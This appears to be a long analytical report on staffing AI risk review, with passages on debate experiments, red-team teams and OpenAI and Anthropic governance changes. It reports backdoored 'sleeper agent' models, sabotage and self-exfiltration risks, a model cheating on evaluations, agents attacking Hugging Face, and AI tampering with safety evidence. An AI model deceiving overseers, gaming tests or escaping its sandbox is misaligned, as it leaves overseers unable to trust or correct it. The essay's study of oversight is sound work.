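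One likely reason for the gap is that Khan's judges could trust the verified quotations. Carro and colleagues suggest that AI judges gained less because debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change an existing belief. In Khan's experiment, even a single expert raised accuracy by 18 points. For a risk officer, the nearest equivalent to a verified quotation is a test log entry she can open herself, so she should ask for the entry behind each important claim. Khan's judges were also a select group, since the researchers kept only 21 of 30 recruits, based partly on the quality of their explanations.

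Two other findings suggest that relying on briefings from one researcher is risky. In Khan's tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Carro and colleagues found that listening to a single expert made people more confident but no more accurate. Confidence was a better sign of accuracy after people had heard both sides. Among judges who had heard a debate and were at least 75% confident, 74% were correct, compared with 61.3% of all the judges in that analysis.

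Groups did somewhat better than individuals. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' separate verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Group discussion afterwards did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. A risk committee could easily copy the first method by having each member write down a verdict and a confidence level before anyone speaks. Replacing the members with an AI model would be harder to justify, because debates made some AI judges more accurate and others less.

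Debaters can also manipulate their judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This probably overstates the effect of ordinary bad rhetoric, because the researchers kept only tricks that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side using a trick, and those who did were less likely to believe that side.

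Speaking order mattered more. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In a release meeting the research team normally presents first, so a risk officer who wants a fair hearing could ask both sides for written arguments and read the objections first. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. They may simply have been more careful, but the result fits the idea that lay reviewers should look for things they can check.

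None of the experiments closely resembles a training or deployment decision. The debaters were AI models, the questions had known answers, and in the two experiments with stated word limits the judges read less than a thousand words. A reviewer in an AI company might have months and could learn a lot. The larger difference is that the researchers gave the debaters opposite positions and told them to win. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that simple debate assumes both sides really will oppose each other. Two researchers who both want a release may not, even if one has agreed to play the critic. The company would probably get a better critic by choosing someone from a team with no stake in the release and rewarding that person for finding flaws.

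## How can a risk team obtain the research expertise it lacks?

An AI company can usually find a researcher to argue against a release for an afternoon, but a risk team needs research expertise every week. It can hire researchers, borrow them, buy outside expertise or ask an AI system. These options differ in the knowledge they bring, how quickly that knowledge goes out of date and how much they reduce the team's independence. The entries in this table are rough judgments.

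| Source of expertise | What it brings | How soon it dates | Cost to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher trained in risk | Experience of training and testing models, including what nobody writes down | Within months, without continued research | Moderate, because former colleagues' work comes up for review |
| Risk specialist trained in AI | Law, hazard analysis, experience of reviews that failed | Risk methods last for years, AI knowledge for months | Low |
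| Researcher on loan | Current knowledge of the company's own systems | Hardly at all during the loan | High, if the researcher returns to the team under review |
| Standing internal team that attacks the safety case | Current knowledge, if the team also does research | Slowly | Moderate |
| Outside specialists | Different methods and rare specialisms | Soon after each engagement | Low, unless they depend on the company's fees |
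| AI tools | Broad technical knowledge and the capacity to read everything | With each new model | High, if the researchers under review built the tool |

### Two hiring routes

Few people have experience of both AI research and risk management. Schuett thought that companies could usually either hire AI experts and train them in risk management, or hire risk managers from other industries and train them in AI. He doubted that adopting the three lines model would influence many people's decisions to apply for or accept a job, even though risk managers from other industries would already know it.

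Researchers probably have less to learn about risk management than risk specialists have to learn about AI research. Textbooks and standards cover most risk management methods, so a researcher can study hazard analysis and then practise on the company's past decisions. No textbook explains how to tell whether a model released last month scored poorly because the model is weak or because the test is. A smaller company may also need the researcher more. Schuett noted that every AI company beyond the early start-up phase has a legal and compliance team, so such a company already employs people with some of a risk specialist's knowledge.

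A researcher's knowledge starts to go out of date when she moves to the risk team. Someone who moved from OpenAI's research staff to its risk staff in February 2026 would have been reviewing Astra by September, and she probably would have had no part in training it. She may also share her old team's assumptions. If everyone there thought 20 attempts at a task were plenty, she may think so too, and her agreement adds little evidence that 20 is enough.

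A risk specialist can gain some research expertise by repeating work that researchers have already done, though she can't acquire frontier expertise in a few months. She could try to reproduce the scores from last quarter's hacking evaluation using only the written instructions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop frontier AI, reports that repeating tests often reveals subtle but important problems. The original team may have made coding errors or used a biased scoring method, or the model may respond very differently to a slight change in the prompt. The specialist would catch fewer of these problems than an experienced assessor, but she would learn how much a score depends on choices that nobody recorded.

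### A risk officer and a researcher on one review

A company can also pair a risk officer, who runs the review, with a researcher, who tests its substance. Anthropic's experience of writing a safety case suggests how much of the work would suit each of them. In 2025 the company prepared a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would commit sabotage, for example by tampering with the results of safety experiments or stealing a copy of itself. The report is about 60 pages long and covers nine routes to catastrophic harm.

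Its lead author described the work in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). The exercise took about six months, and the team spent most of the last several months gathering information. They asked who would notice if the model did something strange, whom that person would tell, whether an alarm would page anyone and how quickly someone would respond. They talked to hundreds of people to get answers. They also discovered that a file permissions problem nobody had been tracking mattered to two or three of the nine routes.

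A good risk officer could have asked nearly all of those questions, and people in aviation or banking ask similar ones in their jobs. The team spent a smaller part of its time arguing over whether the nine routes covered enough that ruling them out would rule out sabotage more broadly. That argument needs a researcher, as does judging whether a piece of evidence supports a claim about the model's intentions.

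The risk officer can also look for flaws in the reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum lists common ones, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, dismissing results that don't fit, and assuming that attackers won't try simple tricks. Anyone trained to read arguments closely can spot some of these. But the Forum wants reviewers of a whole safety argument to know the risk domain and have experience with structured arguments, and a pair is more likely than one person to have both.

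Pairing a risk officer with a researcher fails if the officer controls the final text and dismisses the researcher's points, as some auditors did with their valuation specialists. With the invented figures used earlier, a strong expert with independence and standing changes 73% of flawed decisions. If a risk officer drops a third of the expert's findings before they reach anyone who can act on them, that share falls to 49%. A simple remedy is for the researcher to sign a separate conclusion that nobody else may edit, with the risk officer's disagreements beside it.

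The officer may also defer too much to the researcher. She should mark every claim in the report that rests only on the researcher's word, so that decision-makers can see how much of the review is one person's opinion.

### Researchers on loan

A secondment, in which a researcher joins the risk team for perhaps six months and then returns to research, brings in more current knowledge than any other option. It is also the easiest option for a research manager to cancel. Reviewers are busiest just before a release, when the research team most wants its people back.

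The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects each company licensed to operate a nuclear site to have enough competent people of its own to stay in control of safety. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), describes direct employment as generally the most secure way to do this. A licensee may also count staff seconded from its parent company if it can show that they cannot go back, singly or as a group, unless it has arranged for their work to continue without them. An AI company could similarly forbid research managers to recall a researcher seconded to the risk team until a qualified replacement has started.

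ONR also expects a formal handover when people in certain safety roles change. An AI company could make room for handovers by staggering secondments. If a new researcher arrives every three months and stays for six, the risk team always has two, and one of them always has at least three months' experience.

The independence problem is harder, since a secondee who embarrasses her own research lead may be working for him again a few months later. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to observe cooling-off periods when they move between the industry and auditing, in either direction. Within a company, a long cooling-off period would remove the main advantage of a secondment, which is that the secondee has recent research experience. It would be more practical to keep secondees from reviewing their own team's projects and let the risk team write their performance reviews for the period.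 But in a small company where most researchers work on the same model, the first measure may leave nobody eligible.

### A team that attacks the company's own safety case

Anthropic set up its Alignment Stress-Testing team in January 2024 to look for ways the company's alignment techniques and evaluations could fail. In a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (Hubinger, 2024), the team's leader called it a "second line of defense". The first line was the people who ran the evaluations and built the safeguards. Under the company's safety policy at the time, they wrote a capabilities report after new evaluations and a safeguards report when a model needed protections. The stress-testing team looked for flaws in both reports before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the final decision.

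The team also does research, which is probably why its knowledge stays current. It builds "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave. The term comes from biology, where it means a species studied in order to understand others. In its "sleeper agents" work, the team built models that inserted security flaws into code when the prompt gave the date as the following year, and found that training them to be helpful, honest and harmless did not remove the behaviour. A reviewer can ask of any safety case whether its evidence would have exposed a model like that one.

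The pilot report on Opus 4 was a demanding test of the arrangement. The team had access to the same information as the authors, checked the facts, reanalysed many of the results and wrote a critique. It agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, though it disagreed with some of the framing. METR, the outside evaluator, also reviewed the report and reached a similar conclusion.

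In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say that the drafting and the two reviews led them to revise their account of the threats substantially, and supported changes to training meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. This is a rare public example of review that influenced training decisions. But the account comes from the people under review, and it doesn't separate the contributions of the internal team, METR and the authors themselves. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues rejected some of the reviewers' concerns, and published without waiting for agreement because they thought the issue was timely.

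The review could not have affected the original deployment decision, because Anthropic had released Opus 4 in May 2025 and published the report in late October. Bowman wanted later reports to be much faster. The team later reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and Anthropic gave the team the unredacted text of its risk update on a later model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be very low but higher than for earlier models.

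Reviewers with excellent research expertise can still miss a behaviour that takes days of use to appear. Before Anthropic let Mythos Preview act as an agent more widely inside the company, it ran a new 24-hour review focused on alignment. The most worrying behaviours appeared only later, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The Institute concludes that control should rest more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. A company that hires expert reviewers therefore also has to give them time, or the right to look again after the first week.

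Schuett's tentative advice against giving second-line duties to technical safety teams looks too strict for a team like Anthropic's. That team has an explicit duty to review, and Hubinger told his audience to bring him concerns about the company's safety practices. The team's independence is more doubtful, since its members work for the company and it only advises decision-makers.

Anthropic partly made up for this by showing the team's drafts to an outsider. METR received an unredacted draft of the internal review of the pilot report (METR, 2025) and a draft of the team's review of the Opus 4.6 report (METR, 2026). METR could have noticed if managers had pressed the team to soften its criticism between the draft and the final version. This takes very little effort, and a company could do the same for any internal reviewer.

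### The intelligent customer

Companies can also buy expertise, but the buyer needs some knowledge of its own. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects every licensee that uses contractors for work affecting nuclear safety to be an "intelligent customer". Such a customer understands where and when it needs outside work, specifies the work, sets suitable standards for it, supervises it, and can judge whether to accept the result. ONR says poor decisions about contractors contributed to several events, including the Buncefield oil depot explosion in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010.

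When a contractor writes the safety case for a reactor, the licensee must make sure that the contractor is qualified, uses an appropriate method and starts from the correct data and assumptions. The licensee must also understand the limitations of the analysis well enough to challenge it. It should be able to lead the presentation of the argument to the regulator, but it need not be able to do the detailed analysis itself.

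This standard is useful for a risk team because it requires more than the layperson's checks but less than frontier research expertise. A company could test whether its risk officer meets it by asking her to present a safety case to the board without the research lead in the room. She probably understands enough if she can explain why the team believes the model can't do something, which assumption is weakest and what would change her mind. She doesn't understand enough if she has to defer half the board's questions.

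ONR's questions for licensees would also make a decent job description for a technical reviewer. The reviewer would need to be able to say when the company needs outside help and explain how she specified a test, why she chose one supplier over another, and how she judged the quality of the work. None of this requires publications, and a brilliant researcher who has never commissioned work might do badly at it.

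ONR expects licensees to name the posts that carry these responsibilities in their staffing plans, with contingency arrangements where only one person can do the job. Many AI risk teams would probably depend on one or two such people, and research teams would gladly hire them.

The comparison with nuclear licensees has limits. A licensee chooses its contractors and can reject their work, while a risk team in an AI company can't go to a different research team for the same model. Licensees also have time to learn. At a new power station, the reactor's designer may hold most of the knowledge at first, and ONR expects the licensee to plan how to acquire enough of it during construction. The licensee can then use that knowledge for as long as the station runs. An AI risk team that learned one model thoroughly would have to start learning the next a few months later.

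### Outside specialists

Outside specialists are most useful to an AI company where its in-house knowledge is thin, such as in biological weapons or classified work. The Frontier Model Forum calls this use "supplementation" and distinguishes it from confirming the developer's own tests and from testing a model by independent methods. The distinction matters because a risk officer shouldn't ask the firm that designed a test to confirm that the test was good. The Forum regards outside assessment as a complement to internal processes, not a replacement for them, and notes that few organisations can do it rigorously and securely.

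Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or consortia when no single firm knows enough. They also want outside auditors to disclose financial relationships, and contracts to have standard terms so that a company can't shop around for a friendly auditor. In April 2026, Anthropic changed its safety policy to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. This gives the managers whose work is under review less say over who reviews it.

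An outside reviewer still depends on the company for facts. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report, and in the earlier pilot it had to assume that many of the answers were given in good faith. It expected its methods to fail against a developer trying to game the review. Internal risk staff can help because they can check the answers against the logs.

A risk officer who commissions an outside review should also keep separate reviews of the original document and the revised one, because a review of the final text alone would omit the faults that the specialist caught and the company then fixed. METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report as it stood on 11 February and again after revisions on 3 March, and published both reviews. It recommended that readers use the first, which covers the report as METR originally received it.

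When outside specialists leave, the company loses most of what they know. A risk team can keep a little more of that knowledge by having a staff member work beside the specialists and rerun one of their tests without help a month later.

### AI systems that help the reviewer

AI tools are most useful to reviewers when there is too much to read, as with the many small choices in a training run. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the company's plan to log all critical AI development activities and use AI to analyse the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training that doesn't fit the published document on how its models should behave. A risk officer could then review the 20 most suspicious changes instead of a random 20.

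It is much less clear that AI tools can judge a safety case, because AI judges had mixed results in the debate experiments. But developers can test a tool directly by giving it problems with known answers. Model organisms suit this purpose because their builders know what is wrong with them. In 2025, Hubinger posted work on auditing language models for hidden objectives and on building AI agents to audit models' alignment.

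A risk team could run a simpler version of this test on its own files. For example, it could plant 40 flaws in old release reports, such as a score from the wrong version of the model or a threshold that someone moved after the evaluation. If the tool found 28, its success rate on such flaws would probably be between 55% and 82%. The team should also count how many flaws the tool reports in files that have none, because a tool that flags everything would find all 40. Even a high score is weak evidence that the tool would catch flaws nobody thought to plant.

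A risk officer at a frontier company who relies on an AI model for research expertise faces a conflict of interest, because the best model available will often be the company's own, trained by the researchers under review. Those researchers may also control the model's instructions and decide when to update it. Even if everyone is honest, a model that learned from the research team's work what a good evaluation looks like may approve the team's evaluations for the same mistaken reasons that the team does. In that case, its agreement would be weak evidence that the evaluations are sound.

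A risk team that turns to an AI model for research expertise may be relying on the system it is supposed to assess. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI systems used widely inside AI companies could manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence used to judge those successors' safety. It adds that, once AI can do most AI research, it may also produce much of the analysis behind risk assessments. Anthropic recommends that developers then investigate thoroughly whether AI systems have tampered with key evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests, so a risk officer would be unwise to let a model summarise the transcripts of its own evaluation.

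A reviewer who relies on an AI model for research expertise can reduce the conflict of interest in a few ways. An older model, whose faults users have had a year to discover, is less likely to deceive her than the one under review, though it will also be less capable. A competitor's model would be more independent, but few companies would send their training logs to a competitor. The risk team could also download an open-weight model and run it on the company's own computers, under the team's control. It would probably be weaker than the company's best model, but that may not matter much for searching logs.

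What a risk reviewer asks an AI tool matters as much as which tool she chooses. She can't check its opinion on whether a release is safe, but if she asks for every log entry in which the model under review tried to reach the internet, she can read the entries herself. She still won't know what the tool left out, so someone should search a sample of the logs by hand. If the entries are computer code, that person has to be a technical reviewer.

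## Should technical reviewers report to research leaders?

A research leader who manages technical reviewers can judge their work and offer them a career, but also runs the projects they review.

A reviewer who works inside research hears about decisions while people are still making them. Suppose a training team plans to penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating. A reviewer at the team's weekly planning meeting can object the same day. A reviewer in the legal department might hear about the change three months later, when undoing it would mean throwing away all the training done since. The reviewer inside research can also easily keep her knowledge current by talking over lunch with the people who run the experiments.

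A reviewer who reports outside research can object without opposing her own manager. If the research leader decides her pay and next project, she takes a personal risk by telling him that a model he has promised by a set date isn't ready. He also hears her objection first and can settle it before anyone above him learns of it. After a year working on the model, he may do this because he sincerely thinks she is exaggerating.

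Suppose, using invented figures, that a reviewer who reports to the research leader spots 80% of flawed decisions but pursues only half of her objections, while a reviewer outside research spots 40% and pursues 90%. If managers act on 70% of the objections each reviewer pursues, the insider gets 28% of flawed decisions changed and the outsider gets 25% changed. The outsider would do better than the insider if she spotted 45%. Together, the two reviewers would get about 46% changed if their chances of success were independent, though in practice some flaws would be hard for both to spot.

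### OpenAI moves its safety teams into research

OpenAI folded safety into research in July 2026. On 10 July, Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Heidecke had joined OpenAI as an AI safety analyst in 2021 and had led the team since 2024. His work included evaluations of dangerous capabilities, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.

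PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) describes a staff memo, seen by Wired, in which chief research officer Mark Chen explained that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. As Stan pointed out, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

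Chen gave two reasons. He wrote in the memo that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He said in a statement to Wired that safety work should be integrated with model development and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

The argument about speed is a good one. A three-week review takes up about a ninth of the cycle if the company releases a model every six months, and half if it releases one every six weeks. At the faster pace, a reviewer who starts only when the research team hands over a finished model will either delay every release or rush the review.

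Chen's other reason has a drawback that he did not mention, at least in the passages the press quoted. People who shape a launch decision are partly responsible for it. Under the three lines model, safety staff who help design a release are doing first-line work, however good they are, so the company still needs someone else to question the result.

Glaese's position raises a similar difficulty. She led alignment, and now also leads the staff who test whether models behave as intended. A safety reviewer who concluded that alignment training had taught a model to hide its cheating would be criticising work that Glaese, the reviewer's own vice president, had overseen. But Glaese would understand the finding at once, and could order a change without negotiating with another department.

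### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI created the Preparedness team in October 2023 to study severe risks from its most advanced models. These included persuasion, cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and models that could replicate or adapt by themselves, according to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026). In December 2025 the company advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the technical strategy and execution of its Preparedness Framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the post in February 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness after the July reorganisation was announced.

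In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to TNW's summary, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biological risk and cybersecurity, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. Scandinaro had stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

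On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement. TNW added that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. TNW also admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its own article.

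The newsletter writer aidatumpoint adds, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, that Glaese reports to Chen. This is plausible, since Chen announced the change, but it has weaker support than the other links in the chain of command.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Glaese leads both research and safety | Chen, on the record |
| Jain reports to Glaese | Chen's memo, as Wired described it |
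| Glaese reports to Chen | aidatumpoint |
| Leaders for three risk areas report to Jain | An OpenAI spokesperson |
| OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team | The Financial Times; OpenAI denies it |
| Scandinaro now works on recursive self-improvement | Press reports |

The two accounts mostly agree about who does the work but differ on whether those people still form a team. Scandinaro may be the research leader for AI self-improvement, since that is reportedly his new subject, but the spokesperson named only Jain. The statement also did not make clear whether anyone is still head of preparedness.

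Having a team matters because some dangers span more than one subject. Suppose a model becomes good enough at hacking to break out of its sandbox and good enough at research to retrain a copy of itself. The cybersecurity leader may judge the hacking tolerable because the sandbox is strong, while the self-improvement leader judges the research skill tolerable because the model can't get out. Someone has to consider the two judgments together. At Société Générale, each control team saw only a small part of Kerviel's fraud. In OpenAI's structure, combining the judgments now appears to be the job of Jain, who also runs the rest of safety systems.

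TNW fairly presented the opposing argument that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, and that many security organisations have moved their specialists into engineering teams for this reason. OpenAI also slowed its work on Astra in August, after the reorganisation, so something in the new structure could still stop a model. But OpenAI has not said who made that decision, and it came weeks after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, when almost any structure would probably have produced some caution.

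### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

Whom a reviewer reports to matters less if she can take objections to someone else. At OpenAI, the main route for objections is the Safety Advisory Group. Under the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, the group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and advises the company's leaders on whether to deploy, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The leaders can reject the advice, but the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions.

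That route has become harder for outsiders to follow. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external use, but that the conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. This wording lets a model advance without the group's involvement. OpenAI may only mean that the group skips minor updates, but a reviewer overruled by her manager would want to know whether the group is certain to see her case.

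The advisory group has also lost people. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson said Sandhini Agarwal was leading it. She left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), though she may have handed over the group before then.

OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 commits the company to continuing legal and compliance reviews of whether its risk management functions follow the framework. The general counsel, chief compliance officer, head of safety systems and head of preparedness may all propose changes to it. This gives non-researchers influence over the rules, but checking that a team followed a procedure is different from questioning its conclusion about a model. The framework also gives outsiders a limited way to test the August dispute. OpenAI promises to publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days, so if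 it abolished the post of head of preparedness, the change might eventually appear in the changelog.

Anthropic relies more on a review team of its own, the Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose members also do research.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main internal reviewer | Safety Advisory Group | Alignment Stress-Testing team |
| Reviewers' background | Leaders from several functions | Researchers who study how safety techniques fail |
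| Who decides | Company leaders | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2024 policy |
| Power to block a decision | None, since leaders can reject the advice | None, since the team advises |
| Check from outside management | The board's safety committee | METR has read drafts of the team's reviews, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review |

Neither company gives its main reviewers the veto that Berg's risk managers had over mortgages. One advantage of Anthropic's arrangement is that a named officer shares the decision and answers for the safety policy. How much that helps depends on the officer's other duties. An officer with none could act as a referee between reviewers and researchers, but one who also ran research would have the same conflict of interest as Glaese.

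### Risk staff inside the business

Financial firms have tried something like OpenAI's new structure. Several have set up a dedicated risk team in the first line, alongside the usual second-line risk and compliance staff, because people in the business understand its risks better. The law firm Linklaters' *The second line of defence* reports that front-line staff then paid less attention to their own risks because they assumed the new team was dealing with them. A powerful first-line team could also become a barrier between the second line and the business. It also became unclear whether the second line should repeat the first-line team's work or take a broader view.

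A hurried researcher at an AI company may not think about how a new reward could go wrong because he expects the safety team to review it. If a risk officer asks him about the reward, he may send her to the safety team, where she will get a summary of his reasoning from someone who works for the same vice president as he does.

Linklaters did not conclude that firms should avoid such teams. Firms without them can struggle to show that the first line assesses its risks at all. Linklaters also accepted that front-line staff "will always understand the business better", and recommended that second-line staff get continuous training, regular contact with the first line and seats on the right committees. Its evidence is the experience of a firm that sells advice on the subject, with no figures, so it can suggest what may go wrong but not how often.

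The American regulators' 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, gives Chen's approach some support because it puts rigour above structure. If a reviewer does better work inside research, that is a strong reason to put her there. But the guidance also calls for independence and standing, so a company can't use it to justify this arrangement on the basis of its reviewers' expertise alone.

The two bank failures support the regulators' doubts about structure, but also show why structure still matters. Formal separation did not stop Kerviel's trading assistant from recording fake trades. At JPMorgan, however, a weak reporting line may have helped keep the problem inside the unit. A reporting line can't make a reviewer sceptical, but it affects who hears her doubts.

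Some critics think the main problem is company culture, not reporting structure. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, argued in The Atlantic that the company fixes problems only after they emerge. He wanted AI companies to learn from safety experts in nuclear engineering and aviation. If he is right about the culture, moving reviewers to a different manager would help only a little, because that manager would face the same pressure to release products.

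The better reporting line probably differs between training and deployment decisions. A reviewer who works away from the training teams will miss most of the small choices made in training. Before a deployment, a reviewer outside research has a finished model to examine, and having a different manager helps most when there is pressure to approve it. A company could therefore place some reviewers with the training teams and keep the final release review outside research. The reviewers in research should record their overruled objections so that the outside reviewers can read them before the release.

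### Outsiders with access

An outside organisation can also put its own staff inside the company. On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

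Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded a model for subverting its developers' intentions, whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. A reviewer without research experience could hardly begin to answer these questions. Apollo can look at training data, unreleased models and saved copies from partway through training. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

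These assessors have a stronger claim to independence than anyone in Glaese's organisation, but they are further from the work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

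Those limits remove much of what makes proximity valuable. An engineer might mention to a colleague that the team dropped a test because it kept failing, but is unlikely to say so in a meeting that the company arranged. Even if he does, Apollo can't publish the remark unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes the fact independently, although it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. An employee in a research team would hear such remarks every week, but might hesitate to repeat them.

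### Sitting with researchers, reporting to someone else

A technical reviewer can sit with the researchers without reporting to their leader. She could attend their meetings and read their messages, while a chief risk officer or another executive outside research sets her pay and decides her promotions. The research leader could comment on her work but not rate it. She would also need a written right to take unresolved objections to the board's safety committee without either manager's permission.

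A chief risk officer with no research background would struggle to tell whether a technical reviewer is any good. He might reward her for the number of objections she makes, which would encourage trivial ones. Researchers from a team she doesn't review could assess the technical quality of her work, and he could combine their opinion with his own view of how persistent and clear she was.

Research leaders could still weaken the arrangement without breaking any rule. They could hold the real discussion before the meeting she attends, or move it to a channel she can't see. Her colleagues may also become more careful once they know whom she works for. Continuing with the invented figures above, suppose she sees 70% of flawed decisions, slightly fewer than a reviewer who belongs to research, and presses 80% of her objections. She would then change 39% of flawed decisions, compared with 28% for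 the reviewer who reports to the research leader. But if researchers' caution cut the share she sees to 50%, she would also change only 28%. She can watch for this by noting, for each important training decision, whether she heard about it before or after the team made it.

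## Why do technical risk staff return to research, and what can keep them?

A technical reviewer who sits with researchers watches them every day as they train the next model, work she gave up to write memos about the last one. To join them, she would have to impress the people whose work she reviews. The company can lose her to research, and her wish to move may also change how she reviews while she is still there.

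### What pulls reviewers towards research

In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at a base salary of up to $555,000 (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*), plus equity (Mint, 2026, *'Things to move fast'*). This was one executive post, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary technical reviewer earns. Advertised salaries are also a poor guide to the pay gap between reviewers and researchers, because equity can make up much of a senior researcher's pay.

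The US Patent and Trademark Office is a clearer comparison. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many leave to join the law firms that file the applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann 2018, revised 2024) puts an examiner's pay after two years at roughly $75,000 to $104,000. A former examiner can expect $100,000 or more as a patent agent in most big cities, and a starting salary of as much as $160,000 with a law degree. The paper lists this higher pay as one of the main causes of the office's high turnover.

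Banks had the same problem, and Arndorfer and Minto found that tighter rules on bonuses had not closed the pay gap between the first and second lines. They left open how banks could attract highly qualified people to the second line.

Some technical risk staff return to research for reasons other than money, including computing power and prestige. Companies have reason to give computing power first to projects that improve their models, so a reviewer who wants to train a small model to test a suspicion has to compete with those projects for it. Research also brings more prestige, because a researcher can point to a model that millions of people use, while a reviewer's best work of the year may be a confidential memo that briefly delayed a release.

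Research skills also fade, so a reviewer who expects hers to be out of date in two years has a reason to return to research after one, even if she likes reviewing.

### Who moved, and who decided

Most of the public cases from 2024 to 2026 concern OpenAI, particularly its Preparedness team. Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up the team in 2023. In July 2024 OpenAI removed him from the post and gave him a job focused on AI reasoning, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. OpenAI told staff that he would have a "bigger role within the research organization", but Palazzolo wrote in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that the new role did not look nearly as prominent. Sam Altman called Madry's new research project very important and said that Joaquin Quinonero Candela and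 Lilian Weng would take over the team, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (2024).

Candela gave up the role less than a year later. By then OpenAI had spread preparedness work across several teams, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

Dylan Scandinaro, who became head of preparedness in February 2026, moved from one risk job to another rather than returning to research. He had worked at Anthropic, where he was on an AI safety team, for only about nine months.

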